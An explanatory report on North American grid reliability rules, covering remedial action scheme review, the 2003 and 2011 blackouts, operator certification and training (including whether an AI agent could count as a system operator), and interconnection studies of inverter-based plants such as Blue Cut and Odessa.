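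A change to the network can also force a change to the scheme. If a utility taps one of the plant's two lines to supply new customers, the tap creates a third line section, and the loss of any one section might overload the others. The scheme must monitor the new section and distinguish between the possible outages. This is a functional modification even if the scheme still responds by tripping one unit.

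The rule is practical, since few engineers would correct a setting promptly if each correction took four months. But changing a setting can matter more than changing hardware. If someone set the plant's scheme to arm at 800 MW instead of 600, and a line were lost with the plant at 750 MW, the other line would be 150 MW over its limit and the scheme would do nothing. The engineer would need no new approval to make that change, and the mistake might remain until a later evaluation or a real emergency.

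### After the scheme goes into service

Approval has no expiry date, but the standard sets further duties for as long as the scheme is in use.

| Duty | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluate the scheme against the current network | Planning coordinator | At least every five full calendar years |
| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate when expected | Owner | Within 120 days, or on an agreed schedule |
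| Submit a corrective plan for any deficiency | Owner | Within six full calendar months of learning of it or reporting it |
| Carry out the plan | Owner | On the plan's own timetable |
| Test that the scheme works | Owner | At least every six full calendar years, or twelve if limited impact |
| Update the register | Reliability coordinator | At least every twelve months |

The five-year evaluation is necessary because a scheme can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. Suppose a scheme disconnects a district that uses 100 MW, and the district's demand then grows to 200 MW. A misfire that was once harmless may now push equipment past its limits. The planning coordinator repeats the tests for misfires, component failures and interactions using the current network, but does not inspect the equipment again. It may conclude that the scheme is still effective, needs changes or should be retired.

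Whenever a scheme operates, its owner has to answer four questions. Did the right conditions trigger it? Did it respond as designed? Did it solve the problem? Did it have any unintended or harmful effects? The last question matters because a scheme can work as designed and still make things worse.

The functional test covers the whole chain from measurement to action. Tripping a 900 MW plant's units just to test the wiring would be disruptive, so the owner may test the scheme in segments. A correct operation in a real event also counts as a test, but only for the segments that operated. NERC says some regions used to test schemes every year or two, and describes the longer intervals as a compromise between the cost of testing and the danger of hidden faults.

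The deadlines for repairs are loose. An owner has 120 days to analyse a failure and another six months to submit a plan, about ten months in all, and the standard sets no fixed date for finishing the work. The main pressure on the owner is that the coordinator or transmission operator may have to restrict the grid until the scheme is fixed. For the imaginary plant, that could mean going back to 600 MW, which would be a strong reason to hurry.

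### Why FERC approved the standard

FERC had wanted a uniform review process for a decade. In 2007 it declined to approve or reject three earlier standards for these schemes because they left the regional bodies to write the procedures, and NERC had not filed those procedures. FERC called them "fill-in-the-blank" standards. Two other standards took effect, requiring owners to document their schemes and analyse misoperations.

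FERC approved PRC-012-2 in Order No. 837, *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), because it put all the duties in one continent-wide standard, gave each duty to a suitable organisation, and required a central review before a scheme goes into service. FERC also cited the periodic evaluations, tests and analyses, and the annual update of the register.

FERC ruled that the limited-impact exemption would not weaken the planning standard, TPL-001-4, which specifies how the network must perform after a contingency. For certain contingencies, for example, planners may not rely on disconnecting more than 75 MW of customers beyond those the failed equipment was supplying. That limit still applies when a scheme is limited impact.

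A group of grid operators and a body representing the New England states asked FERC to confirm that planners could assume all schemes operate correctly when checking these requirements. FERC declined to interpret the planning standard in that proceeding. So a planner might count on a limited-impact scheme to act, even though PRC-012-2 did not require the scheme to work after a component failure.

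Bonneville, a federal power agency in the Northwest, and the transmission company ITC wanted NERC's glossary to define "limited impact" formally. Bonneville argued that the standard's footnote did not explain how "limited impact" schemes differed from others, and proposed defining them as schemes that affect only a local area, whose boundaries the owner would set. FERC decided that no definition was necessary, because the schemes vary so much and only this standard uses the term. The decision leaves much to the coordinator's judgement, but Bonneville's definition would have let owners set the limits of their own exemptions.

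Bonneville also objected to the four-month review. It said western reviewers finished in two weeks and asked for a four-week limit. FERC preferred a single period for the whole continent and noted that the parties could agree on a shorter one. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, warned of duplicated work where schemes cross boundaries and proposed requiring renewal of every scheme after five years. FERC saw no reliability benefit in renewal, since the five-year evaluation would already lead to a scheme being confirmed, corrected or retired.

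### What happened without such a review

The outage of September 8, 2011, in Arizona, southern California and Mexico shows what can go wrong when nobody examines these schemes together. FERC and NERC (2012) reconstructed more than 100 events that took place in less than 11 minutes. The first was the loss of a 500 kV line in Arizona that carried power west towards San Diego. The line had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade, and under the N-1 rule its loss should have been harmless.

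Power that had been flowing through the line moved to other routes. Some went through the smaller network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in California's southeastern desert. Two of its transformers were soon carrying 130 percent of their normal rating. The district had set their relays to trip at 127 percent, and the relays disconnected them within 40 seconds. More power then had to reach San Diego from the north through five lines known as Path 44.

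Two remedial action schemes made the situation much worse. The S Line scheme was meant to protect a transformer in the irrigation district from overload by tripping generation and then, if necessary, a 230 kV line called the S Line. It tripped more than 400 MW of generation that San Diego was relying on, and then tripped the line. At that moment, the transformer was carrying 38 percent of its normal rating, and its own overload protection would not have acted below 178 percent.

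The loss of that generation increased the flow on Path 44, which was already heavy enough to trigger the second scheme. That scheme, at the San Onofre nuclear station, was meant to separate San Diego's network from that of Southern California Edison, the utility to the north. It opened all five lines at once. The station's turbines sped up, their control systems shut down both nuclear units, and San Diego and the Mexican state of Baja California lost power.

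In the inquiry's simulations, San Diego would have kept its power if the San Onofre scheme had not acted. If the S Line scheme had tripped only the line and not the generation, the San Onofre scheme would not have operated, and only the irrigation district would have been blacked out. The simulations are fairly strong evidence, because the team first checked that its model reproduced the recorded flows. FERC and NERC, however, blamed most of the failure on poor operations planning and on operators' limited awareness of conditions outside their own systems.

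Neither scheme had received a proper study. The irrigation district supplied the S Line settings without checking that they were coordinated with its own transformer protection. The local utility in San Diego, which installed the settings, checked them only against its own equipment. No one had reviewed whether the scheme was still needed after new equipment removed the original reasons for it.

Edison believed it did not have to study the San Onofre scheme because it had classed the scheme as a "safety net" for extreme events. The investigators simulated a misfire on an otherwise normal day and found that it could black out San Diego whenever the city's demand exceeded about 3,500 MW. Demand exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010, roughly a tenth of the year. The investigators recommended an urgent check of the scheme and suggested that Edison consider switching it off in the meantime.

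Both schemes had gone unreviewed because of their category. NERC's definition covered them, but the western region used a narrower one that excluded safety nets and local area protection schemes. The S Line scheme was in the second group. The region widened its definition on October 1, 2011, about three weeks after the blackout.

PRC-012-2 would have addressed much of this. A reviewer following its checklist would have had to ask how the two schemes interacted, and a misfire study at San Onofre would probably have revealed the danger to San Diego. The five-year evaluation should have shown that the S Line scheme was obsolete. The single-component tests would not have caught the S Line problem, because nothing in the scheme broke and it acted at the settings its engineers had chosen.

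The case also shows a weakness in the later rule. NERC went on to accept the western class that included the S Line scheme as limited impact without a new review. The S Line scheme itself may not have kept that classification, because the inquiry had called for its prompt reassessment. But other schemes in the class could keep theirs until their first five-year evaluation, even though the outage had already shown that a "local" scheme could contribute to a regional blackout.

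A reviewer with a wide view and broad authority still depends on accurate data. The western reliability coordinator issued no directives during the 11 minutes. In its real-time model, the first two transformers to trip had half the electrical impedance they had in the region's planning model, so their calculated loading was off by about 16 percent.

### How often protection goes wrong

NERC publishes no comparable test of how well PRC-012-2 has worked, but it counts misoperations of protection systems in general. A misoperation is a failure to act, a delayed action or an unnecessary one. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that the misoperation rate is the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations.

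NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent.

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The fall in the misoperation rate in 2024 was statistically significant, but it came partly from a rise in the number of operations. The number of misoperations fell by only 3 percent from the year before, and their average estimated impact did not fall.

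Misoperation rates differ widely by region. In 2024 the rate was about 4.3 percent in Texas and 12.3 percent in the Northeast, where it had risen from 8.3 percent in 2023. NERC attributed part of the Northeast's increase to flooding and part to equipment that misoperated again before its owner had finished the corrective plan. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3 percent for the West in the last quarter of 2025, with 53 misoperations. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen projected that the Midwest's 2025 rate would be similar to its 2024 rate of nearly 6 percent.

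Most misoperations do little harm because of the N-1 rule, but they are common in larger disturbances. Of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analysed for 2024, 34 involved a misoperation. The misoperations may not have caused or worsened all 34 events, but the count fits the pattern of 2011, when automatic equipment turned one failure into many.

Incorrect settings and faulty relays are the most common causes of misoperations. *NERC MISOPS*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category. Both findings matter for remedial action schemes, because a misfire can trigger several actions at once and an owner can change a setting without a new approval.

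These rates come mostly from ordinary protection, so they cannot show whether custom schemes do better or worse. They can also miss a badly conceived scheme. The S Line scheme tripped at its prescribed settings, so a count of equipment that failed to work as intended might have recorded a correct operation. A NERC working group has begun to look beyond these rates. In a July 2026 update, NERC (2026) described plans for an annual report that would examine individual misoperations in enough detail to help protection engineers, with the first edition due by the end of the year.

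## What does a system operator's certificate establish?

A remedial action scheme gets approval for one place and one job, while system operators need a more general approval, the NERC certificate. It shows that an operator has passed an examination on running the bulk power system and has kept up with the required courses since. It doesn't show that the operator knows a particular company's network or has ever handled an emergency.

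Other rules are meant to fill that gap. Each company must train its operators for the tasks at its own desks and check that they can do them. NERC must also certify a company before that company may act as a reliability coordinator, balancing authority or transmission operator.

### Who needs which certificate?

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires these three kinds of organisation to put certified system operators at every desk that controls the grid in real time. The knowledge required depends on the desk:

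| Area of competency | Reliability coordinator | Transmission operator | Balancing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness and operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection and control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voltage and reactive power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Balancing generation and demand | Yes | No | Yes |
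| Scheduling power exchanges with neighbours | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reliability of the whole interconnection | Yes | No | No |

There are four certificates. The reliability operator certificate covers all eight areas and is valid at any desk. A reliability coordinator's staff must hold it. A transmission operator's staff may instead hold the transmission certificate, and a balancing authority's staff may hold the balancing and interchange certificate. A combined certificate is valid for both jobs.

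Auditors can check compliance with PER-003 from paperwork. The company must produce a list of its desks, the work schedules, and each operator's certificate number and expiry date. Any desk without a properly certified operator counts as a severe violation, and the standard has no lesser grades.

An uncertified person may still do the work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk, who keeps ultimate responsibility for it. This lets trainees learn on the real grid.

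### The examination and its upkeep

NERC says the aim of certification is a workforce that meets "minimum qualifications". A working group surveys certified operators across the industry about their jobs and uses the results to write a content outline for each of the four exams. Certified operators then develop the questions with help from test design specialists and tie each question to a task in the outline.

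The exams are multiple-choice and test knowledge of job skills and NERC's standards. A candidate might have to choose how to raise the voltage in an area short of reactive power, or what to do first when a line exceeds its emergency limit. Someone who has never operated the controls can answer both questions.

A certificate lasts three years, and operators renew it by taking approved courses. NERC has long required 200 hours of coursework for the reliability certificate, 160 for the combined one and 140 for each of the other two. Every certificate requires 30 hours of simulation, according to a 2023 article on operator training by Bose, Podmore and Spanel. Tabletop exercises and emergency drills count as simulation, as do sessions on a simulator.

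If an operator has too few hours at the expiry date, NERC suspends the certificate. The operator has up to a year to make up the hours and cannot work at a real-time desk without supervision in the meantime. If the operator is still short of hours after a year, NERC revokes the certificate and the operator must pass the exam again.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, also has its own certification exam. Hoke (2026) reminded PJM's members in *DTS Update* that people can keep the credential by retaking the exam. A retest can reveal what an operator has forgotten, while course hours mainly show attendance. But courses can include drills, which a written test cannot.

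NERC still listed the same four exams in November 2025. The change NERC (2026) described in July 2026 was administrative. It planned to move its certification records to a new database on November 5 and to stop taking course submissions for seven to ten days beforehand.

### Training for a particular desk

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) requires each company to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability on its network. The company must document how it chose them and review the list every calendar year. For the imaginary city with three import lines, one task would be to cut imports to 400 MW within 30 minutes of losing a line. The company then writes training materials based on the list, delivers the training and evaluates the programme once a year.

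The company must also verify, "at least once", that each operator can perform each assigned task. A supervisor's dated check sheet is acceptable evidence. NERC's guidance recommends a measurable result where possible, such as bringing an overloaded line back within its limits by the correct procedure. If the company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can perform it. Otherwise the standard doesn't require a second check, so an operator might have last demonstrated a task ten years ago.

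Some companies deal with an interconnection reliability operating limit, which if exceeded could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading. Their operators must have emergency training on a simulator or other technology that reproduces the grid's behaviour. The first version of PER-005 required emergency training for every system operator, according to FERC's *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), which proposed to approve it. In the current version, the simulator requirement is the only one specifically about emergency training, although other companies may include emergencies in their task lists.

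The main argument for simulators is that emergencies are rare. Bose and colleagues point out that an operator who learns only on the job may wait years to experience enough of them. Early simulators were of limited use because they could model fewer than 100 buses, the points where lines and equipment meet. By about 2000 they could model thousands and replay real emergencies.

A simulator has a model of the grid, a copy or imitation of the control room, and a desk for the instructor. To train someone for the imaginary city, the instructor could start with 800 MW of imports and open one line. The trainee sees the other two lines reach their limits and has to telephone the local power plant, played by the instructor, for more output. The program records which screens the trainee opened and what actions they took. If imports are still above 400 MW after 30 minutes, the instructor can fail a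 second line and show the trainee what happens next. The instructor and trainee can then rewind the simulation and try again.

Most simulators calculate the state of the grid once a second and assume that frequency is the same throughout a connected area. That is good enough for training, because an operator's screens update only every few seconds. However, a trainee can practise responding only after a relay has acted, not during the fraction of a second in which it acts.

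Bose and colleagues call NERC's and Europe's requirements for simulation "not very specific" and want the standards to encourage more simulation. Two of the three work for simulation and training companies, so they have a commercial interest in the recommendation. Still, PER-005 does not specify how many scenarios an operator must face, how hard the scenarios should be, or what score is sufficient.

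### Certifying the company

A well-trained operator can do little if the data are wrong or the telephone doesn't work. That is the main reason to certify organisations as well as people. The certification team can ask operators to show how they would use the company's tools, and can require the company to fix gaps before it starts operating.

This process still leaves much to the company once operations begin. The certification has no fixed expiry date, so routine audits have to catch any later decline. NERC's manual for registering and certifying organisations may soon change as part of new rules for large computing sites. Texas RE listed the manual among the documents on which NERC was taking comments until September 18, 2026.

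### Does a system operator have to be a human being?

NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an "individual at a Control Center" of a reliability coordinator, balancing authority or transmission operator who "operates or directs the operation of" the bulk power system in real time. This definition took effect in July 2016.

The definition is hard to apply to anything but a human, although it doesn't use that word. PER-003 is a standard for "personnel", who are expected to have certificates and work schedules. An AI agent that directed the grid would not be an "individual" in the ordinary sense, and it would not clearly count as uncertified "personnel" who may work under supervision.

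The definition of a system operator did not always include the word "individual". *Standard Authorization Request Form* (Bradish, 2010) traces the term to a 1999 legislative proposal that defined a system operator as "any entity" that operated a bulk power system or was responsible for doing so. That wording would not have covered software either, because its examples were all organisations, such as transmission companies. By 2010 the term meant a person at a desk, and people disagreed about which desks it covered.

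Bradish, who worked for a generating company, wanted to exclude power-plant operators from the definition. He argued that they could not see the flows on transmission lines or calculate the effect of a contingency, and that they needed instructions from someone who could before acting. NERC's later definition leaves them out. So a system operator is someone who can see the network and has the authority to act on it, not just someone who controls large equipment.

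PER-005 similarly requires training for dispatchers at a generating company's central office if they may turn a grid operator's direction into specific instructions for individual plants, but not if they only relay instructions unchanged. The requirement depends on whether someone exercises judgement, and it would be sensible to apply the same test to software.

### Cutting off customers without asking

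System operators can order blackouts. If the city with three import lines has lost one and has no spare power plant, the operator must disconnect 400 MW of customers within half an hour. There is no time to get a manager's approval, so companies give operators the authority in advance to shed load without it.

NERC's standards place the underlying duty on the organisation. TOP-001, a standard on transmission operations, requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to act, or instruct others to act, to keep their areas reliable. The recipient of an instruction must obey unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. IRO-001 gives reliability coordinators the same kind of power over the other operators. An earlier standard on load shedding required operators to cut off customers if other measures had failed, rather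 than risk an uncontrolled failure.

Most of these orders are given by telephone, and NERC has a separate standard, COM-002, to prevent misunderstandings. If an operator tells a plant to reduce unit 2 to 200 MW, the person at the plant repeats the instruction, though not necessarily word for word, and the operator confirms or corrects it. If the person at the plant heard "unit 3", the operator hears the mistake before anyone touches the controls.

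COM-002 requires this three-part exchange for spoken instructions between two people in an emergency. The company must train people in its communication rules before they issue instructions, and must check at least once a year whether they follow those rules. When one instruction goes to many people at once, the sender must confirm that at least one of them has received it.

### The blackout of August 2003

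Much of the thinking behind operator training comes from the 2003 blackout, as do the mandatory standards. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where operators had the authority to act but did not know they needed to.

At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, stopped working. The screens still showed data, but no new alarms appeared and nothing warned the operators that the software had stalled. Engineers at General Electric, which made the software, later traced the fault to a race condition, in which two parts of a program interfere with each other because they use the same data at the same time. The server that ran the alarms failed at 2:41, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server shortly after 3:00, but the alarms still didn't work, and the staff did not check with the operators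 whether they did.

Meanwhile, between 3:05 and 3:42, three 345 kV lines failed after sagging into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The first was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load, which would not have worried anyone. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines and should have raised an alarm.

The operators had other clues. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 2:32 to ask about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm. Power plants and neighbouring control rooms also called during the next hour. The operators took more than an hour to realise that their information about the grid was wrong.

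The reliability coordinator, MISO, should have been able to warn them, but it had no reliable calculation of what the next contingency would do. Its state estimator, a program that combines thousands of measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, had been producing bad results since 12:15 because it had the wrong status for a line. An analyst corrected the error, then forgot to turn the program's automatic schedule back on.

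Smaller 138 kV lines around Akron took up the extra power and failed one after another. At 4:06, a relay disconnected another 345 kV line because high current and low voltage together resembled a short circuit. From then on, events moved too quickly for operators to respond. About seven minutes later, the blackout had reached eight states and Ontario.

The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout estimated in its 2004 final report that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before that relay acted could have prevented the wider collapse. This would have been a large local blackout, but a small fraction of the 61,800 MW eventually lost.

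The task force criticised both the training and the tools. FirstEnergy had software for calculating the effects of contingencies but did not run it routinely, and it had no procedure for telling operators when their monitoring had failed. Some operators and reliability coordinators lacked adequate training in recognising and handling emergencies. NERC's investigators said the most notable gap was the lack of realistic simulations and drills. In early 2004, NERC told operating companies to give their staff at least five days of emergency training a year.

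More of the knowledge the exam tests might not have helped much. An operator could know the N-1 rule and still fail to apply it to a line that wrongly appeared to be in service. A drill with a failed alarm system would have addressed the problem more directly, as would a separate program to monitor the alarm software, which NERC now requires.

### Does certification improve performance?

NERC began certifying operators in the late 1990s, several years before the blackout. By September 2011, when San Diego lost power, certified staff had been mandatory for four years. Yet investigators again found that operators had known too little about conditions outside their own networks. These cases show that certification is not enough to prevent a large blackout, though it may still have some effect.

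A fair test of certification would compare similar control rooms with and without certified operators, but this is difficult in North America because PER-003 applies to all of them. Comparing blackouts before and after the rule would not isolate the effect of certification, because after 2003 utilities also cut back trees, bought better software and came under mandatory standards.

Bose and colleagues report that Europe has no central certification programme like NERC's. European rules instead require each transmission company to train its control-room staff, supervise them during training and then certify them internally. Comparing outages in Europe and North America would provide little evidence about the effect of NERC's examination, because the networks also differ in equipment, markets and operating rules.

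The case for certification therefore depends mostly on inferences from event reports. Investigators find that an operator did not recognise an emergency, and conclude that better training would have helped. That conclusion is often plausible, particularly when a short drill would have covered the same problem. But investigators mostly study failures, and seldom write long reports about operators who noticed a strange reading and reduced the flow on a line before anything went wrong. Event reports can also make a mistake look more obvious than it was, because the investigators know what happened next.

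The evidence seems stronger for realistic practice than for the written exam. The 2004 inquiry identified specific skills that operators lacked, and operators can practise those skills on a simulator. The exam excludes candidates who don't know the basics and gives operators at neighbouring companies some shared knowledge, which should help when they have to solve a problem over the telephone.

Simulators could provide better evidence. A company could give many operators the same emergency and see whether those with higher exam scores or more recent practice brought the grid back within its limits sooner. Bose and colleagues describe tools that already record the necessary data. However, the operators would know they were in an exercise and would expect something to go wrong.

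### What the exam takes for granted

An exam for human operators can be narrow because the candidates have much in common. Someone who can explain voltage collapse can nearly always read a screen, follow a conversation and remember what happened an hour ago, so the examiners don't need to test these abilities. The employer also interviews candidates, checks their references and watches them work as trainees beside a certified colleague.

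Common sense is the least secure of these assumptions. FirstEnergy's operators were experienced, yet they were slower than one might expect to become suspicious when the alarms went quiet while the telephone kept ringing. They did eventually put the clues together, though no one had written a rule for that situation.

Human operators also fear the consequences of a mistake. They can lose their jobs, NERC can revoke their certificates for serious misconduct, and they may live in the city that loses power. This fear usually makes them careful, but it can also make them hesitate to cut off customers when they should, since people will see the blackout they caused but not the larger one they prevented. Because of this danger, the 2004 task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines.

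Finally, a certificate belongs to one person, who can work at only one desk at a time. If that person misunderstands something, the error affects one control room for one shift, and the colleague who takes over may notice it. An AI agent with the same misunderstanding could be working in fifty control rooms at once. A high score on operator questions would therefore be weaker evidence about an AI model than about a person, because the exam leaves untested much that can be assumed of a human candidate.

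The rule that companies verify each task "at least once" similarly rests on the reasonable assumption that an operator who can do a task this year will still be able to do it next year, though perhaps a little less well. That assumption is less safe for an AI model, because its supplier can replace it overnight and keep the same name.

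## How do interconnection studies decide whether a plant's controls may connect?

Before a power plant may connect to the grid, engineers must simulate its effect on the network in an interconnection study. For a solar, wind or battery plant, they also have to consider software, because the code in the plant's inverters determines how it responds to trouble on the grid. Planners usually test a model of this code rather than the code itself, and in several large disturbances since 2016, plants behaved in ways the models had not predicted.

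### From application to agreement

A developer who wants to build, say, a 200 MW solar farm applies to the transmission provider, the company or regional operator that runs the local high-voltage network. In most of the United States, the process follows Order No. 2023, which FERC issued in July 2023. Texas has its own process because FERC has little authority over its network.

Transmission providers used to study applications one by one in order of arrival. As FERC's *Explainer Interconnection Final Rule* describes, they must now study them in clusters and finish each cluster study within 150 days. The study has three main parts:

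- A steady-state study checks whether lines and transformers stay within their limits when the plant is running, including after a contingency.
- A short-circuit study calculates how much current would flow during a fault. A circuit breaker can interrupt only so much current, and a new plant may push an old breaker past its limit.
- A stability study simulates the seconds after a disturbance, to see whether generators stay in step and whether voltage and frequency recover.

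Next, a facilities study determines what equipment the connection needs and what it will cost. The two sides then sign an interconnection agreement. If a large project drops out, the transmission provider may have to study the rest of the cluster again.

Developers pay for the studies and for the network upgrades their plants require. Plants in a cluster split the cost of an upgrade in proportion to how much each contributes to the need for it. If the 200 MW solar farm and a 100 MW neighbour together require a $30 million upgrade, and each megawatt has the same effect on the overloaded line, the solar farm's share is $20 million. Under FERC's default rules, the developer gets this money back over time as credits for transmission service, but several regional operators leave most of the cost with the developer.

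Other rules discourage speculative applications. The developer must show control of 90 percent of the site when applying and all of it before the facilities study. The developer must also pay deposits. Linklaters' *FERC Adopts Major Interconnection Process Reforms* puts these at up to 10 percent of the plant's upgrade costs to enter the facilities study and 20 percent on signing the agreement. For the solar farm, the second deposit would be $4 million. A developer who withdraws may owe a penalty if the withdrawal raises costs or causes delays for others.

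A transmission provider can reject an incomplete application or remove a developer who misses a deposit. If the grid lacks capacity for a plant, the provider generally can't reject it for that reason and must identify the upgrades that would make the connection safe. Many developers give up when they see the price. The technical requirements are firmer, because a plant that has not met them can be kept from operating even after the agreement is signed.

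The process is slow. At the end of 2022, more than 10,000 applications were waiting, and 68 percent of the studies completed that year were late. Order No. 2023 replaced the old "reasonable efforts" standard with penalties for late studies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from application to operation, up from less than two years for one completed in 2008. Those plants went through the old process, so the figures don't show whether the new one is faster.

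### Why the software matters

A coal, gas, nuclear or hydroelectric plant has a heavy rotor that turns in step with the grid. When a short circuit pulls the voltage down for a twentieth of a second, the rotor keeps turning and the generator keeps producing current. This follows from the physics of the machine, so nobody has to program it.

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current. An inverter switches that current on and off thousands of times a second to make alternating current, and software controls the timing. Most inverters are "grid-following", meaning they measure the grid's voltage wave and time their current to match it. During a fault the wave is distorted, and the software has to keep the inverter running, pause it or disconnect it within milliseconds. FERC notes that ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a fault, has to be programmed into these plants.

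One setting can therefore make two plants with identical hardware respond differently to the same fault. More worryingly, dozens of plants with different owners can respond in the same way because their inverters came from the same manufacturer. The N-1 rule covers single losses, but a shared flaw in the code can turn one short circuit into the loss of many plants. Studying one plant at a time is poorly suited to finding such common-cause failures.

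### Simulating the wave itself

An ordinary stability study tracks the size and timing of the voltage wave but not its detailed shape. It usually treats the three phases of the power line as balanced and calculates in steps of a few milliseconds. That works well for heavy rotors, which swing back and forth over seconds, and it lets engineers simulate a whole interconnection with thousands of generators. But the fast controls in an inverter respond to details this method leaves out.

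Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage and current waveforms of each phase separately, often in steps of about 50 millionths of a second, or more than 300 steps per cycle at 60 hertz. An EMT study can show an inverter losing synchronization with the grid during a fault, or the controls of two neighbouring plants working against each other.

EMT studies take much more computing power, so engineers usually simulate only the area around the plant in full detail. The studies also need an accurate model of the inverter's code. Manufacturers commonly supply this model as a compiled file to protect their trade secrets, so a planner can run it but can't read it. The planner has to trust the manufacturer about the code and the plant's owner about the settings.

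If the transmission provider does an EMT study, the developer must supply a validated model for it, but NERC has no continent-wide rule that requires such a study. FAC-002-5, a draft that dealt with EMT modelling in interconnection studies, failed its first ballot in late 2025 (ERCOT, *IBRWG NERC Activities Update*, 2025). The drafting team began revising it, but the project was on hold by late August 2026 (Henry, *August 2026 NERC Update*, 2026).

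### Permission in stages

After the agreement is signed, the owner must commission the solar farm before it can run at full power, which means configuring and testing the installed plant. ESIG's *IBR Plant Commissioning Best Practices II* (2025), an account of an industry meeting, describes the purpose as demonstrating safe, reliable and compliant operation before commercial operation begins. Engineers check the wiring and relays, compare the inverters' settings with those in the study, and test whether the plant follows instructions to change its power or voltage.

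These tests cover normal operation much better than emergencies, because nobody wants to short-circuit a 500 kV line to test a solar farm. The plant's response to a fault, which matters most for the wider grid, therefore remains a prediction until a real fault happens nearby.

Grid operators limit the risk by giving permission in stages. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses separate approvals, and the European Union has a similar system for its largest plants.

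| What the plant may do | Texas | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Take power from the grid to energise its own equipment | Approval to energize | Energisation operational notification |
| Generate while testing continues | Approval to synchronize | Interim operational notification, normally for up to 24 months |
| Operate normally | Approval for commercial operations | Final operational notification |

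Under the European system, the owner of a plant with a final notification must apply for a limited operational notification if the plant temporarily loses a required capability or undergoes a significant modification. The limited notification lasts up to 12 months. If the plant still doesn't comply after that, the grid operator can refuse to let it run.

### The Blue Cut fire

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a group of major power lines northeast of Los Angeles and caused 15 faults, all of which relays cleared normally. The fault at 11:45 a.m. lasted 2.49 cycles, about 0.04 seconds. Solar generation fell by 1,178 MW, even though the fault didn't disconnect any solar plant from the grid.

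NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) traced the loss to three causes:

| Approximate loss | What the inverters did |
|---|---|
| 700 MW | Misread the frequency as 57 hertz or lower and tripped |
| 450 MW | Stopped producing current because the voltage was too low |
| 100 MW | Tripped on excess direct current, for reasons still under investigation |

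The frequency of the western network never fell below 59.867 hertz. But the fault had distorted the voltage wave, and the inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle, if they measured 57 hertz. A cycle lasts 16.67 milliseconds at 60 hertz and 17.54 at 57, so an inverter that timed a single cycle would have wrongly measured 57 hertz if the fault delayed the wave by about 0.9 milliseconds.

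The second group of inverters stayed connected but stopped injecting current while the voltage was outside their normal operating range, a response engineers call momentary cessation. They then took about two minutes to return to full output. The inverters that tripped stayed off for about five minutes or longer.

NERC's standard at the time, PRC-024-2, contained graphs of the conditions in which a plant must not trip. Outside those limits, a plant was allowed to trip if it needed to protect its equipment, but many manufacturers thought it had to. Some manufacturers and owners also thought momentary cessation was allowed inside the limits, because the inverter stayed connected. In both cases, the code implemented a misreading of the standard, and it would have passed a test based on the same misreading.

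Once they knew what to look for, Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. Edison's monitoring system took readings only about every four seconds, so some losses may have been larger than recorded. The inverter manufacturers proposed a time delay before a frequency trip. NERC then sent the industry an alert about inverter settings, as ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* recounts.

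### Odessa, twice

Inverters could still fail in other ways after the frequency setting was fixed. On May 9, 2021, a fault near Odessa, Texas, led to the loss of more than 1,100 MW of solar power. NERC (2021) reported that some of the affected plants were up to 200 miles away. The investigators found that the largest losses came from inverters that lost synchronization with the grid and from others that tripped on high voltage.

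A second fault near Odessa, on June 4, 2022, caused a larger loss of generation. Solar plants lost about 1,700 MW, and gas-fired plants also tripped, bringing the total to 2,555 MW. That was only 195 MW below the largest sudden loss Texas prepares for, 2,750 MW.

Many of the same solar plants failed in both the 2021 and 2022 Odessa events. ERCOT's *Odessa 2 Update* (2022) reports that one plant lost 147 MW each time, and that a pair of plants lost 205 MW in 2021 and 196 MW in 2022. Inverters from a single manufacturer accounted for 1,116 MW of the solar loss in 2022, nearly two thirds. The second event came more than a year after the first, and a report had been written in that time, but the plants had evidently not been corrected.

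All of these plants had gone through the connection process, but the usual stability models left out many of the protective functions that tripped them, so even a careful planner would not have seen the problem. NERC's *May/June 2021 Odessa Disturbance* lists better modelling and studies among the changes needed to address the root causes.

WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more events between March and June 2024, including losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 MW. Protection systems again cleared the original faults correctly.

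### Hornsea and the British power cut

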